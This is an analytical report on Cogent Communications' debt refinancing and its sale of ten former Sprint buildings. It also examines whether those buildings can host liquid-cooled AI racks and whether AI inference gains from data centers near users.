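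Lenders usually compare a company's debt with its EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), a rough measure of operating cash earnings. Cogent's net leverage, which is debt minus cash divided by yearly EBITDA, was 6.79 at the end of March 2026. In November 2025, the company had promised not to resume share buybacks until net leverage fell to 4, according to AllMind AI's *Cogent (CCOI) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. It cut its dividend by 98% at the same time.

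Cogent's quarterly results add up to about $294 million of adjusted EBITDA for the year to March, so a ratio of 6.79 means net debt of about $2 billion. To reach a ratio of 4 on the same earnings, Cogent would have had to cut that debt by about $820 million, more than three and a half times what I Squared paid for the ten buildings.

### What the noteholders agreed to

The notes due in 2027 pay 7% interest, according to Latham & Watkins (2024), the law firm that advised Cogent when it sold $300 million of them. They are unsecured, so their holders have no claim on particular assets. Cogent also had $600 million of secured notes that pay 6.5% and fall due in 2032. If Cogent fails to pay those, the holders can claim the assets it pledged.

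Cogent wanted to replace the unsecured notes with new secured ones, because lenders normally charge less when they have collateral. But the new lenders would have shared that collateral with the holders of the 2032 notes, and the contract for those notes limited this kind of borrowing to 4 times earnings.

In March, Cogent planned to stay under the limit on its secured leverage by moving about $569 million of long-term fiber leases to another of its units and renting the fiber back for ten years, according to Yahoo! Finance's *Cogent Communications Details $750M Secured Refi Plan, Data Center Sale Talks*. The leases would then no longer count as the main group's debt. Quartr's *Cogent Communications (CCOI) J.P. Morgan 2026 Global Leveraged Finance Conference summary* (2026) puts the resulting secured leverage at 3.91, just inside the limit.

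Cogent instead made a deal with the noteholders. On June 15, two weeks before the sale closed, holders of a majority of the 2032 notes let it raise the limit from 4 to 4.75. Cogent reported that in return it had to use the proceeds of certain data center sales to retire debt at a discount, with at least half going to the 2032 notes. It also accepted restrictions on moving fiber leases out of the group, which seem to rule out the March plan.

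The noteholders needed that promise because the data centers belonged to subsidiaries outside the group bound by the notes, so Cogent could otherwise have kept the sale money out of the group. Schaeffer said Cogent chose this structure to spare noteholders the cost of carrying the buildings. That was fair to them while the buildings drained cash, but it also left them without a claim on the $225 million.

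Cogent moved all the net proceeds into the group but reserved only part of them for debt. Schaeffer described a commitment of at least $175 million, while Thaddeus Weed, the chief financial officer, said Cogent had set aside $168 million at closing, about three-quarters of the net proceeds. Neither explained why the two figures differed.

Cogent can meet a limit of 4.75 with net leverage above 6 because the limit covers only secured debt, and the contract measures earnings more generously than Cogent does in its own leverage figure. The ratios Weed gave for the end of June imply about $1.21 billion of secured debt and $430 million of yearly earnings under the contract. With those figures, Cogent could add roughly $510 million of secured debt under the old limit, too little to replace the $750 million, and about $830 million under the new one. This calculation is rough because such contracts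 usually contain other allowances, but it shows why Cogent wanted the change.

### Buying debt at 90 cents on the dollar

The 2032 notes were trading below their face value, the amount Cogent has to repay when they mature. Interest rates had risen since Cogent issued the notes in June 2025, which made their 6.5% rate less attractive, and investors presumably also worried about the company.

Cogent bought back debt with a face value of $20.4 million in June at about 92 cents on the dollar, and another $118.4 million in July at about 90 cents. The average price was 90.348 cents, which works out to $125.4 million for $138.8 million of debt, and Cogent reported the $13.4 million difference as a gain. Weed put the cash paid slightly higher, at $126.2 million, perhaps because he included fees or interest.

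Buying notes back at a discount let Cogent cut its debt by more than the $125.4 million it spent, because a borrower owes a note's face value regardless of its market price. A holder who sold a $100 note back to Cogent for $90.35 gave up the right to collect $100 in 2032. Cogent also saves about $9 million a year in interest on the retired notes.

The buyback lowered *net* leverage much less, because Cogent's cash fell along with its debt. Net debt fell only by the $13.4 million discount, which lowered the ratio by about 0.05. Nearly all the improvement in net leverage came when Cogent received I Squared's money.

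The low price of the 2032 notes also suggested that refinancing would be more expensive. Investors buying at that price could expect to earn about 8.8% or 8.9% a year, which Schaeffer treated as a guide to what new lenders would charge. At 8.9%, borrowing $750 million would cost about $67 million a year, compared with $52.5 million at the current 7%. The extra $14 million or so would offset most of what Cogent saves on interest and on running the ten buildings.

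The order of repayment was also risky. Cogent spent $125 million on debt that wasn't due for six years, while it had to find $750 million within a year. The discount on the 2032 notes was larger, and buying them was part of what Cogent did in return for the noteholders' consent. But the consent would be of little use if Cogent could not then sell the new notes.

### How much of the fall in leverage came from the sale

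Cogent reported net leverage of 6.23 at the end of June, down from 6.79 three months earlier. The table shows an estimate of what the figure would have been without the sale or the small June buyback it funded.

| | End of March | End of June | End of June, without the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net debt | $2.00 billion | $1.82 billion | $2.04 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA over the past year | $294 million | $292 million | $292 million |
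| Net leverage | 6.79 | 6.23 | 7.0 |

The sale lowered the leverage ratio by about 0.77, more than the reported fall of 0.56, so leverage would have risen without it. Cogent was still spending more than it took in, which added to its net debt. Its free cash flow was minus $35.3 million for the quarter, according to StockStory's *Cogent (NASDAQ:CCOI) Misses Q2 CY2026 Sales Expectations* (2026), up from minus $100.2 million a year earlier.

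Even the net leverage ratio of 6.23 understates Cogent's debt burden, because much of the money from T-Mobile improves the ratio twice. T-Mobile now pays Cogent about $25 million a quarter for taking over the Sprint network. Cogent includes these payments in its adjusted EBITDA, and they make up more than a third of the $71.1 million it reported for the second quarter. It also subtracts the amount T-Mobile still owes, $151.5 million at the end of June, from its debt. Without the T-Mobile money in either figure, net leverage would be a little over 10.

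The sale also added an accounting gain of $130.7 million to Cogent's second-quarter operating result. StockStory reports an operating margin of 50.5%, which on revenue of $235.6 million means an operating profit of about $119 million. Without this gain, Cogent would have had an operating loss of about $12 million, or 5% of revenue. It lost about $32 million in the same quarter of 2025, so the business had improved but was still unprofitable.

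The gain also lifted Cogent's earnings to $1.38 a share, when analysts had expected a loss of $1.01. It was worth about $2.60 a share before tax, so Cogent would almost certainly have reported a loss without it. Revenue and adjusted EBITDA, which the gain did not affect, fell short of analysts' forecasts.

### The 2027 notes after the sale

Cogent had a reason to wait until summer to refinance, because repaying the 2027 notes before June 15, 2026, would have required it to compensate their holders for lost interest. In August Schaeffer said he expected to complete the refinancing by the end of September. He also hoped to use some of the remaining sale proceeds to borrow less than $750 million.

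September passed without a deal. The rating agency S&P then cut Cogent's credit rating from B- to CCC+ because of the missed refinancing, according to *Cogent通訊延遲債務再融資釀危機 標普降評股價應聲下跌一成* (方, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. S&P gives ratings in the CCC range to borrowers that it thinks may not be able to pay unless conditions are favorable. Cogent had also hired the investment bank Evercore and the law firm Latham & Watkins to help with the 2027 notes. Latham had worked on Cogent's earlier borrowing, so its role was not alarming in itself, but Cogent's shares fell 10% on the day of the news.

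Cogent still had no refinancing to announce on its November 5 earnings call. According to Walen (2026), in *Cogent Communications (NASDAQ:CCOI) Announces Earnings Results*, it was considering several proposals but gave no terms or date. It suspended the dividend until it had settled on a plan. The notes due in June 2027 were down to $700 million, so Cogent had apparently retired about $50 million of them since August.

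Cogent's total debt fell by $197 million in the third quarter. The July purchases of 2032 notes and the $50 million account for most of that. Walen gives leverage of 6.94, but this is gross leverage, which does not subtract cash, so it isn't comparable with the earlier net figure of 6.23. Gross leverage was about 7.5 in June. It fell mostly because Cogent used cash to reduce its debt, and the net figure had already subtracted that cash.

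Third-quarter adjusted EBITDA rose to $73.9 million from $71.1 million in the second quarter but was flat from a year earlier. Cogent lost 62 cents a share, down from 87 cents in the third quarter of 2025. The July buyback probably explains most of that improvement, because Cogent had said it would record an $11.8 million gain on those purchases in the third quarter, worth about 23 cents a share before tax.

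Cogent's share price fell during this period. It was $17.78 on May 29, three days after Cogent announced the sale to I Squared, according to Google Finance's *Cogent Communications Holdings Inc*, and had been as high as $54.37 within the previous year. It closed at $9.92 on August 7, after the second-quarter results, and at $3.98 on November 6. At $3.98, all of Cogent's shares together were worth about $204 million, less than the $225 million I Squared had paid for the ten data centers.

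That comparison doesn't mean the rest of Cogent was worth nothing, because shareholders own only what is left after lenders are paid, and Cogent owed lenders more than $2 billion. With so much debt, a modest fall in the value of the business can wipe out most of the shares' value. The share price does suggest that investors saw a serious chance of shareholders ending up with very little.

### Management's case and the analysts' doubts

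Schaeffer argues that the business is getting healthier even as it shrinks. Cogent has been dropping services it delivers over other companies' lines and selling more on its own network, where it keeps more of the revenue. Sales on its own network made up 64% of revenue in the second quarter, up from 57% a year earlier. Wavelength revenue reached $16 million in the third quarter, 57% more than a year before. Cogent also cut 207 jobs in the year to June, and its capital spending was falling.

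He expects revenue to grow by 6% to 8% a year over several years and EBITDA margins to widen by about two percentage points a year. Margins have widened, but revenue has not grown. Cogent repeated the growth forecast in November after reporting another decline in revenue.

On the August call, several analysts asked why wavelength sales weren't growing faster. Schaeffer said many customers lacked the power or equipment to use the wavelengths they had ordered. Ana Goshko of Bank of America asked about the debt and pointed out that Cogent was not generating positive free cash flow, which buyers of its new notes would want to see. Schaeffer answered that Cogent was "okay on cash flow" with T-Mobile's payments but that without them "it is challenging." He said the payments would end in about two years or less. The last payment is due sooner than that, in November 2027, five months after the notes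 are due.

T-Mobile's payments add about $100 million a year to adjusted EBITDA. Management expects about $45 million of remaining costs from the Sprint takeover to end in 2027, according to AllMind AI. At current revenue, Schaeffer's two points of margin would add roughly $18 million a year. Even if those gains were separate from the $45 million in savings, Cogent would need about three years to replace T-Mobile's payments. New lenders would probably lend for longer than that, so the plan could still work for them, but it leaves little room for another bad year.

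Walter Piecyk of the research firm LightShed noted that EBITDA was lower than a year earlier just as Cogent was trying to borrow. Schaeffer replied that it had risen since the first quarter, and Piecyk said it always rises at that time of year. Piecyk also asked why Cogent didn't sell its internet addresses. Cogent owns 37.8 million addresses of an older type that is in short supply, and leases out about 15 million. Schaeffer thought leasing would earn more than selling in the current market. Leasing may earn more over several years, but it doesn't produce much cash before June 2027.

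Goldman Sachs lowered its price target for Cogent's shares from $16 to $12 after the August results but kept a neutral rating, according to StockStory's *Why Cogent (CCOI) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026). Three months later, the shares were at a third of the new target.

More building sales would help but would not solve the problem. In November Cogent had non-binding letters of intent to sell four more former Sprint sites for about $100 million, one-seventh of what it owes in June, with closings planned for early 2027. Schaeffer told Goshko, "I don't think we can asset sell our way to perpetual cash flow growth."

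I Squared may have paid less because Cogent had $750 million of debt due in 13 months and couldn't wait indefinitely for a better offer. There is no direct evidence of this, and Cogent had turned down the earlier buyer's request for a loan in February. The debts also create a small risk for I Squared. If it has a claim against the subsidiary that sold the buildings, it may have to rely on the parent company's guarantee, and the parent may not have the money to pay.

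## What it takes to run AI hardware in these buildings

AI companies often buy their chips in complete cabinets, or racks, that draw far more power than ordinary ones. Lenovo sells one, the GB300 NVL72, based on a design by the chipmaker NVIDIA. It holds 72 AI chips and draws 135 kilowatts (kW), and up to 155 kW at peak. At another network company's data center in Kansas City, a standard cabinet gets 3 kW and a "high density" one gets 5 kW, according to the directory page *Lumen*.

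Sales flyers for four of the ten buildings give some idea of how far those buildings are from supporting such a rack. Cogent issued the flyers for Elkridge and Phoenix, and Avison Young, a property broker, issued those for Chicago and Anaheim, both titled *Wholesale Colocation*. None is dated, and Cogent warned readers that it did not guarantee the details.

### From the utility to the rack

Utilities deliver power to buildings like these at several thousand volts. A transformer lowers the voltage to 480 volts, and switchgear, a set of heavy switches and circuit breakers, divides the power among the building's circuits. Each feed can carry only as much current as its transformer, cables and breakers allow.

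Elkridge and Chicago each have three feeds of 3,000 amps. Large buildings use three-phase current, for which power is volts times amps times 1.73, so each feed can carry about 2.5 MW and all three about 7.5 MW. The flyers advertise the same total for each building, so it appears to be the sum of the equipment ratings, with no reserve. US electrical rules generally limit a continuous load to 80% of a breaker's rating unless the maker has certified it for more, which would leave 6 MW. If the operator wants to keep every customer running when one feed fails, it can count on only 5 MW.

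The Phoenix and Anaheim buildings don't fit this pattern. By the same calculation, their feeds could carry about 13 MW and 8 MW, but the flyers advertise only 3.37 MW and 4 MW. Perhaps the utilities have promised only that much, or some feeds are backups. If I Squared's 53 MW is the sum of figures like these, it mixes different measures. MarketBeat's *Cogent Communications Highlights Data Center Sales, AI Demand in Deleveraging Push* (2026) reports that Schaeffer used the phrase "gross inbound power capacity" for all the former Sprint buildings. This suggests that Cogent was measuring power where it enters a building.

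An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) contains the batteries that power the computers until the diesel generators start. It also handles smaller disturbances that don't require the generators, as the California Energy Commission's *Walsh Data Center* describes for a California project.

Backup equipment can sharply limit how much power an operator can sell. US Signal's *Phoenix, Arizona Data Center and Colocation Services* describes a small site near Phoenix with a feed of 1,500 kilovolt-amperes (kVA), a unit roughly equal to a kilowatt. The site has 1,000 kW of generators and 500 kW of UPS capacity, so the batteries can support only about a third of the feed's capacity.

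The flyers also list "protected" power without defining it. In Chicago it is 6.92 MW, although the building has 6 MW of generators. In Chicago, Anaheim and Phoenix, protected power is exactly 0.58 MW less than total power, even though Chicago has about twice the supply of the other two. The protected figure therefore looks like total power minus a standard deduction, perhaps for Cogent's own equipment, rather than a measurement of what the backup systems can supply.

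Batteries may be the weakest part of the electrical system. Data Center Map's *Saragon Anaheim* lists a single 80 kVA UPS, which could not support one GB300 rack. Atlanta has one 160 kVA unit, according to Data Center Map's *Saragon Atlanta*, enough for one rack at its normal load. Data Center Map's *Saragon Phoenix* lists two 400 kVA units, which together could support five racks, or two racks if either unit had to be able to carry the full load alone. Kansas City is better equipped, with several units of 200 to 500 kVA, according to Data Center Map's *Saragon Kansas City*. These entries may be incomplete, and the Phoenix entry wrongly places the building in Detroit. But unless they leave out most of the batteries, an AI tenant that wants full battery backup would need a lot of new equipment.

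Distribution units split the power from the UPS among the cabinets. Switch's *Data Foundry 02 Data Center* lists 500 kVA units at a large purpose-built site in Texas. One such unit could supply about a hundred 5 kW cabinets but only three GB300 racks. Each GB300 rack also needs larger cables and breakers than a 5 kW cabinet. At an older Cogent site in Anaheim that was not part of the sale, a standard cabinet comes with one or two 110-volt, 20-amp circuits, according to Data Center Map. Each circuit can deliver at most 2.2 kW, so a GB300 rack would need more than 60.

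The 480-volt supply itself should not be an obstacle. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes a reference design for NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks that also uses 480 volts.

### Getting the heat out

Most data centers cool their computers with air. Fans draw cold air through the cabinet, and air handlers cool the warm air that comes out. About 400 cubic feet of air would have to pass through the rack every second to carry away 135 kW while warming by 10°C (18°F). That air would enter the front of an ordinary cabinet at about 20 miles per hour, and the fans would have to force it through narrow gaps between tightly packed parts. Fan power also rises much faster than airflow. Less than a gallon of water per second can carry the same heat with the same rise in temperature.

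Air cooling therefore becomes impractical well below 135 kW. Data Center Map lists one recent air-cooled site that allows up to 20 kW per rack. Many data centers can support at most 60 kW, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*.

In a GB300 rack, liquid flows through hollow metal plates, called cold plates, that sit directly on the chips. Vertical pipes called manifolds collect the warm liquid and carry it to a coolant distribution unit. There a heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's water without mixing the two liquids, and pumps send the cooled liquid back to the chips. The building's water then carries the heat to equipment outside or on the roof. A weak point anywhere along this route, such as pipes that are too narrow or water that arrives too warm, limits the whole system even if the outdoor coolers are large and the pumps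 are powerful.

Even this rack needs some air cooling. Lenovo says 118 kW of its heat goes to liquid and 18 kW to air, so the air load alone is more than three times that of a 5 kW cabinet. The old air handlers could still be useful for this, since twenty-eight such racks would give off about 500 kW to the air and Elkridge's air handlers have a nominal capacity of roughly six times that.

The final step is to release the heat outdoors. A chiller works like a large refrigerator and can make water colder than the outside air, but it uses a lot of electricity. A dry cooler just blows outside air over the pipes, which is cheaper but can't cool the water below the air temperature. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin racks use only liquid cooling and can take water at 45°C (113°F), which is warm enough for dry coolers in most places. On the hottest afternoons in Phoenix, when the air can be warmer than that,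 an operator would still need chillers or cooling towers, which cool water by evaporating some of it.

All four buildings with flyers already have chillers and pipes that carry cold water to air handlers. This is the best evidence for I Squared's claim that the sites can support liquid cooling, because an operator could connect coolant distribution units to the same system. But except in Phoenix, if the operator keeps some chillers in reserve, the rest can't cool AI hardware using all of the advertised power. The table compares the heat the chillers could remove with an estimate of the power left for computers, which is each building's power divided by 1.4 to account for cooling and losses.

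| Site | Advertised power | Power left for computers | All chillers running | One chiller of each size in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elkridge | 7.5 MW | 5.4 MW | 4.5 MW | 3.0 MW |
| Chicago | 7.5 MW | 5.4 MW | 4.6 MW | 2.8 MW |
| Anaheim | 4.0 MW | 2.9 MW | 3.1 MW | 1.8 MW |
| Phoenix | 3.4 MW | 2.4 MW | 5.3 MW | 2.6 MW |

Operators normally keep spare chillers so that they can repair one without shutting customers down. With those spares set aside, only Phoenix has enough cooling for its advertised power. Elkridge would fall short even with every chiller running. Chicago has smaller cooling units that the table leaves out, and with those it could barely cool its advertised power if nothing broke. The equipment may also have lost capacity with age.

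### What an old network building may need

Saragon would have to run new pipes from the existing water system to the racks and install pumps, coolant distribution units, filters and leak detectors. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes an alternative, a cabinet beside the rack that moves heat from the liquid into the room's air. This avoids the new pipes, but the air handlers and chillers must then remove all the heat, so it suits a few racks better than a full hall.

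Three of the four buildings would need more outdoor cooling to use their full power. Dry coolers take up roof or yard space, and neighbors may object to the noise. The lots range from 2.5 to 5.1 acres, so some sites probably have room on the ground.

Floors may need strengthening. A Vera Rubin rack weighs about 4,000 pounds, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*, and stands on roughly eight square feet, so it puts about 500 pounds on each square foot. Designers of telephone buildings commonly allowed for about 150 pounds per square foot across a room. Steel frames or empty floor around each rack could spread the weight, and a ground-floor concrete slab may need no work. But TeleGeography's *Can Data Centers Keep Up with AI Demand?* reports that some AI racks now reach 6,000 pounds and that builders are abandoning raised floors for reinforced slabs.

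The electrical system would need larger cables, new distribution units and more batteries, and perhaps new switchgear. AI chips working on the same task can all start or stop at once, causing sudden swings in power use. NVIDIA puts capacitors in the Vera Rubin rack to smooth these swings, but an engineer would still have to check how the old generators and breakers respond. Some of the equipment may be very old. Elkridge still has tanks of Halon, a fire-suppression gas that the United States stopped producing in 1994.

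### How many AI racks would fit

A data center's power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is its total power divided by the power its computers use. A PUE of 1.4 is reasonable for these buildings. Flexential, an operator listed in NVIDIA's *DGX-Ready Colocation Data Centers*, reports 1.25 to 1.40 for its buildings, and older data centers often have a higher PUE.

The average Saragon site has 5.3 MW. Dividing by 1.4 leaves about 3.8 MW for computers, or 28 GB300 racks at 135 kW each. The result changes with the rack:

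| Rack | Power per rack | Average site, 5.3 MW | All ten sites, 53 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, normal load | 135 kW | 28 racks | 280 racks |
| GB300, peak load | 155 kW | 24 racks | 244 racks |
| Vera Rubin | 227 kW | 16 racks | 166 racks |

These totals are upper bounds because existing customers and Cogent's own equipment already use some of the power, and an AI tenant also needs cabinets for storage and networking. The average site could hold 31 GB300 racks at normal load if the PUE is 1.25, but only 24 if it is 1.6.

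The Vera Rubin estimate is consistent with Supermicro's plans. Supermicro sells a 16-rack block of 1,152 chips that runs on a 5 MW power supply. NVIDIA is more optimistic and plans on 40,000 chips per 100 MW, which would put 29 racks in the average Saragon building. That is 180 kW per rack including cooling, less than the 190 kW that Hashrate Index gives for the rack alone at its lower power setting. NVIDIA's figure is based on a very large site running its own power-management system, so it doesn't apply well to a converted telephone building.

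At 50 square feet each, including aisles, 28 AI racks would need 1,400 of the roughly 26,000 square feet of colocation space at an average site. They would use all the power in a Saragon building and leave most of its floor empty. The same power spread over 900 ordinary cabinets would give each about 4 kW, close to the Kansas City standard.

### What I Squared promised

I Squared Capital used its strongest language in the heading of its May announcement, which promised "Liquid Cooled High Density Enabled" buildings with 53 MW of "Immediate Power Availability". Cooling and existing customers rule out a literal reading of the power claim, that a new tenant could start using 53 MW immediately. The heading also implies that the buildings already had liquid cooling, but I Squared gave no example of it running in any of them.

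The firm commits to much less in the text of the same announcement. A tenant can't tell from "installed power capacity" how much power is still available, how much has backup, or whether the utility will supply the full amount at all times.

Saying the buildings are "capable of supporting" liquid cooling is an even weaker claim. Almost any building with enough power and a water supply can support it if someone pays for the equipment. At least four of these buildings already have chilled water, which makes the claim more believable than it would be for a warehouse, but the claim doesn't commit I Squared to having any liquid-cooled racks ready by a given date.

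Saragon's August launch announcement, *$1B Capital Commitment Launches Phoenix-Based Data Center Firm*, no longer uses the word "immediate". It refers to installed capacity and "liquid-cooling capabilities" and says the company "will" support liquid-cooled deployments. I Squared Capital's *Portfolio Company News* uses similar wording. Neither the May announcement nor the August one gives a maximum power per rack, which is probably the first number an AI customer would ask for. Some competitors publish theirs. On NVIDIA's list, Colovore offers 35 kW per cabinet, ScaleMatrix offers 52 kW, and Aligned says its design can exceed 300 kW.

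### The cost and time of a retrofit

Neither I Squared nor Saragon has published a retrofit budget or timetable for the ten buildings, and few operators disclose what such work costs. One public example is Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that agreed in June 2024 to adapt about 200 MW of its sites for CoreWeave's AI computers, at an estimated cost of $300 million, or $1.5 million per megawatt. It expected the sites to be running within about a year.

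At that rate, adapting the roughly 38 MW available for computers in the Saragon buildings would cost about $57 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, because Core Scientific made its estimate before the work began and for much larger sites, while Saragon would need separate engineering, permits and spare equipment at each of its ten small sites. But even at three times the rate, the work would cost about $170 million. I Squared could spend about $220 million before its total passed the average cost of new construction.

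Getting more power from the utility may take longer than the building work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that data centers of more than 100 MW could wait up to seven years for a connection from Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia. In late 2025 it reported that two finished data centers of about 48 MW each in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the local utility could not yet supply them. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average delivery time for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025. These are difficult cases, and adding 2 or 3 MW to an existing building may be much easier. Still, TeleGeography reports that laying hundreds of miles of fiber to a power source is now often cheaper than waiting for new transmission lines.

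It is uncertain whether more power is available at most of the sites with flyers. Avison Young says it is in Chicago, while the other three flyers say only that the seller was checking with the utility. Phoenix may have the most room to grow, since its feeds and generators are both much larger than its advertised 3.37 MW would require.

Cogent's Phoenix flyer also lists the building's floor area as 48,751 square feet and its lot as 4.2 acres, or about 183,000 square feet. The 183,715 square feet that Phoenix Business Journal reported as the building's size is therefore almost certainly the lot. If so, the $8.3 million deed price is about $170 per square foot of building, not $45. The price per megawatt is about $2.5 million.

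The main argument for retrofitting is speed. The grid connections, generators and chilled water are already there, and Saragon can upgrade one room at a time as tenants sign up. Newer chips also get more work out of a fixed power supply. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin can produce up to ten times as much AI output per megawatt as the GB200, its rack from two generations earlier. The newer chips would make Saragon's limited power more useful, but they wouldn't give it an advantage over competitors, who can buy them too.

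The same rapid progress is also a reason for caution, because pipes and cables sized for one generation of racks may be too small for the next. The GB200 rack drew about 120 kW, the GB300 draws 135 kW and Vera Rubin draws up to about 230 kW. Upgrading a building in use risks an outage for existing customers. Each site can hold at most a few dozen of these racks, so few tenants share the cost of spare chillers and on-site technicians, while a large new campus can spread that cost over thousands of racks.

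Saragon could avoid much of this by starting with smaller machines. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* describes an eight-chip Rubin server that draws about 24 kW. Customers can fill a rack with these gradually, though each server still needs liquid cooling. NVIDIA's older eight-chip DGX B200 draws about 14 kW and can be cooled with air alone. With new circuits and better airflow, a room in one of these buildings could probably take a few DGX B200s long before Saragon finished a full liquid-cooling system.

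## Whether AI inference needs data centers near its users

I Squared expects AI computing to move from remote training sites toward the people who use the models, which would make city buildings that already have power and fiber more valuable. Steve Orlando, Saragon's chief executive, said at the company's launch that "businesses of every kind bring compute closer to their users", according to I Squared Capital. He called AI inference the "newest driver" of demand, after older ones such as content delivery and corporate systems. The buildings could therefore fill with other tenants even if AI computing doesn't move closer to users.

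The case for running AI inference near users depends on how much time a nearby data center saves and what an AI company has to give up to use one.

### The delay that distance adds

Light travels through glass fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond (a thousandth of a second), or two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The request has to go out and the answer has to come back, so the delay is roughly:

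round trip = 2 × route length ÷ 200 km per millisecond, plus equipment delays

Anthropic leased about 401 MW in July at a large campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, according to *Akamai shares jump more than 20% on $11.6B Anthropic computing deal* (Riley, 2026). Hawesville is about 2,850 km in a straight line from Los Angeles, where Saragon has two buildings. Cables follow roads and railways and detour through network hubs, so 4,000 km is a reasonable guess for the route. At 200 km per millisecond, a round trip between a user in Los Angeles and the campus takes 2 × 4,000 ÷ 200 = 40 milliseconds, and routers add a few more. With 50 km of fiber between the user and the Burbank building, the round trip would take half a millisecond, so the local building saves about 40 milliseconds.

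Los Angeles is a favorable case for Saragon. Saragon's Nashville building is less than 200 km from Hawesville, and its Chicago building is less than 100 km from the New Carlisle campus in Indiana. If the fiber routes are again 40% longer than the straight lines, a round trip takes under 3 milliseconds from Nashville and under 1.5 milliseconds from Chicago, so a local building saves almost no time in either city.

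Opening a new connection can multiply the delay. The user's device and the server normally exchange messages twice to open a secure link before the device sends the request, so distance would delay the first answer from Hawesville by 120 milliseconds. An AI company can avoid most of this delay by putting a small server in each city that keeps a link to the main site open. That server needs no AI chips and takes up very little space.

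### How long the models take

A model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The first token takes longest because the model has to process the whole request and often has to wait for a free chip. The remaining tokens then stream out. Distance between the user and the data center delays the start of the stream but does not slow it down.

Digital Applied (2026) timed 30 combinations of models and providers weekly for 90 days in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 typically took 0.85 seconds to produce its first token, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 1.1 seconds, and a version of GPT-5.5 that reasons at length before answering took 67 seconds. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a newer model, took about 21 minutes for an average task in Artificial Analysis' test suite, at about 110 tokens per second (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

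| What the user waits for | Time | 40 milliseconds as a share |
|---|---|---|
| First token, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.85 seconds | 4.7% |
| First token, GPT-5.5 | 1.1 seconds | 3.6% |
| Answer of about 300 words (400 tokens), Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 seconds | 0.7% |
| First token, GPT-5.5 Pro with long reasoning | 67 seconds | 0.06% |
| One test task, Gemini 4 Neon | 21 minutes | 0.003% |

Running a model in a data center closer to its users saves too little time for most people to notice in chat, and the saving is negligible for long reasoning. A faster model would help users far more. Google's Neon, for example, takes about 15 minutes less per task than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

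Supporters of local inference often cite larger network delays. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) reports delays from tens to hundreds of milliseconds, depending on the service and the user's location. Delays are longest for people far from the countries that host the servers, so this range is little evidence of the delays in Chicago or Houston. *Solving AI Foundational Model Latency with Telco Infrastructure* (2025), which argues for running AI in telephone companies' facilities, puts typical round trips at 50 to 150 milliseconds and the network's share of total delay at 20% to 40%.

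That share comes from a 2022 paper, written before chatbots commonly gave long answers. It also seems inconsistent with the paper's figures for a large language model, which include at least 200 milliseconds of computing per token. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take 20 seconds, and a network delay of 150 milliseconds would be less than 1% of the total.

### Speech, agents and robots

Delay matters more in live speech, because people in conversation usually leave a gap of only about 200 milliseconds between speakers. A delay of 40 milliseconds is a fifth of that. A voice assistant may also use separate models to recognize speech, compose a reply and speak it, and the delays add up if those models run in three different places. Running all three at one site, even a distant one, solves most of that problem. Providers whose models are already very fast would benefit most from moving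 them closer to users. Digital Applied recorded a first token in 0.18 seconds on a service using the chipmaker Groq's specialized hardware, and 40 milliseconds is more than a fifth of that time.

Small delays also accumulate for agents, AI programs that carry out a task in many steps. An agent that makes 1,000 calls in sequence from Los Angeles to Kentucky spends 40 seconds on the network, about 3% of a 21-minute task like Neon's. That share could be 20% or more with very short calls to a fast model. But a company can run the agent's program beside the model, so that only the user's instruction and the finished result cross the country. Proximity matters more if the agent has to keep consulting a database the company holds in, say, Atlanta.

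Robot control is the clearest case for a short network path. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) estimates delays for a model that takes in camera images and instructions and returns robot movements. A chip on the robot takes about 53 milliseconds to compute each set of movements. A much more powerful NVIDIA B100 chip in a nearby server takes about 3. Including network time, the total for the server is about 8 milliseconds over Wi-Fi or 28 over 5G.

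These figures suggest that a delivery robot in Los Angeles could benefit from a data center in the city's area. Adding the half-millisecond trip to Burbank would leave the 5G total at about 28 milliseconds, much faster than the robot's own chip. Adding the 40-millisecond trip to Hawesville, Kentucky, would raise the total to about 68 milliseconds, which is slower than the chip.

A factory can do better by putting the server on site. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) found that an on-site server with a high-end chip cut the delay to as little as a third of that with the robots' own chips. It also cites earlier work in which running the model on board shortened a robot's operating time by up to 45%. A mobile robot also has to cope with losing its connection. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends deciding separately where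 to run each control task, because fast movements need predictable responses while high-level planning can tolerate slower ones. That leaves city data centers with the tasks in between, and few robots create such demand yet.

### Why one large site is cheaper to run than ten small ones

To generate a token, a chip must read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If the model fills 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 8,000 gigabytes per second, about the speed of a B100, each reading takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the chip can generate 80 tokens per second for one user. If 50 people are using the model, the chip can read the weights once and compute the next token for all 50. It then generates nearly 4,000 tokens per second in total, and each user still gets close to 80.

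Batching means serving many requests at once on one machine. It greatly reduces the cost of each token, but only when there are enough requests to fill the batch. As the batch grows, the arithmetic eventually takes longer than reading the model's weights from memory. Each request also needs memory for its own intermediate results. *SkyLB* (2025), by Xia, Mao and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that some requests need several gigabytes, which limits each copy of a model to tens of requests at a time.

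It is easier to keep batches full at a large site than at a small one. Suppose ten city sites each handle an average of ten requests at a time, and requests arrive at random. To run out of room only rarely, each site needs capacity for about 20 requests, for a total of 200. A single site handling all 100 requests needs capacity for only about 130, because lulls in some cities tend to offset random peaks in others.

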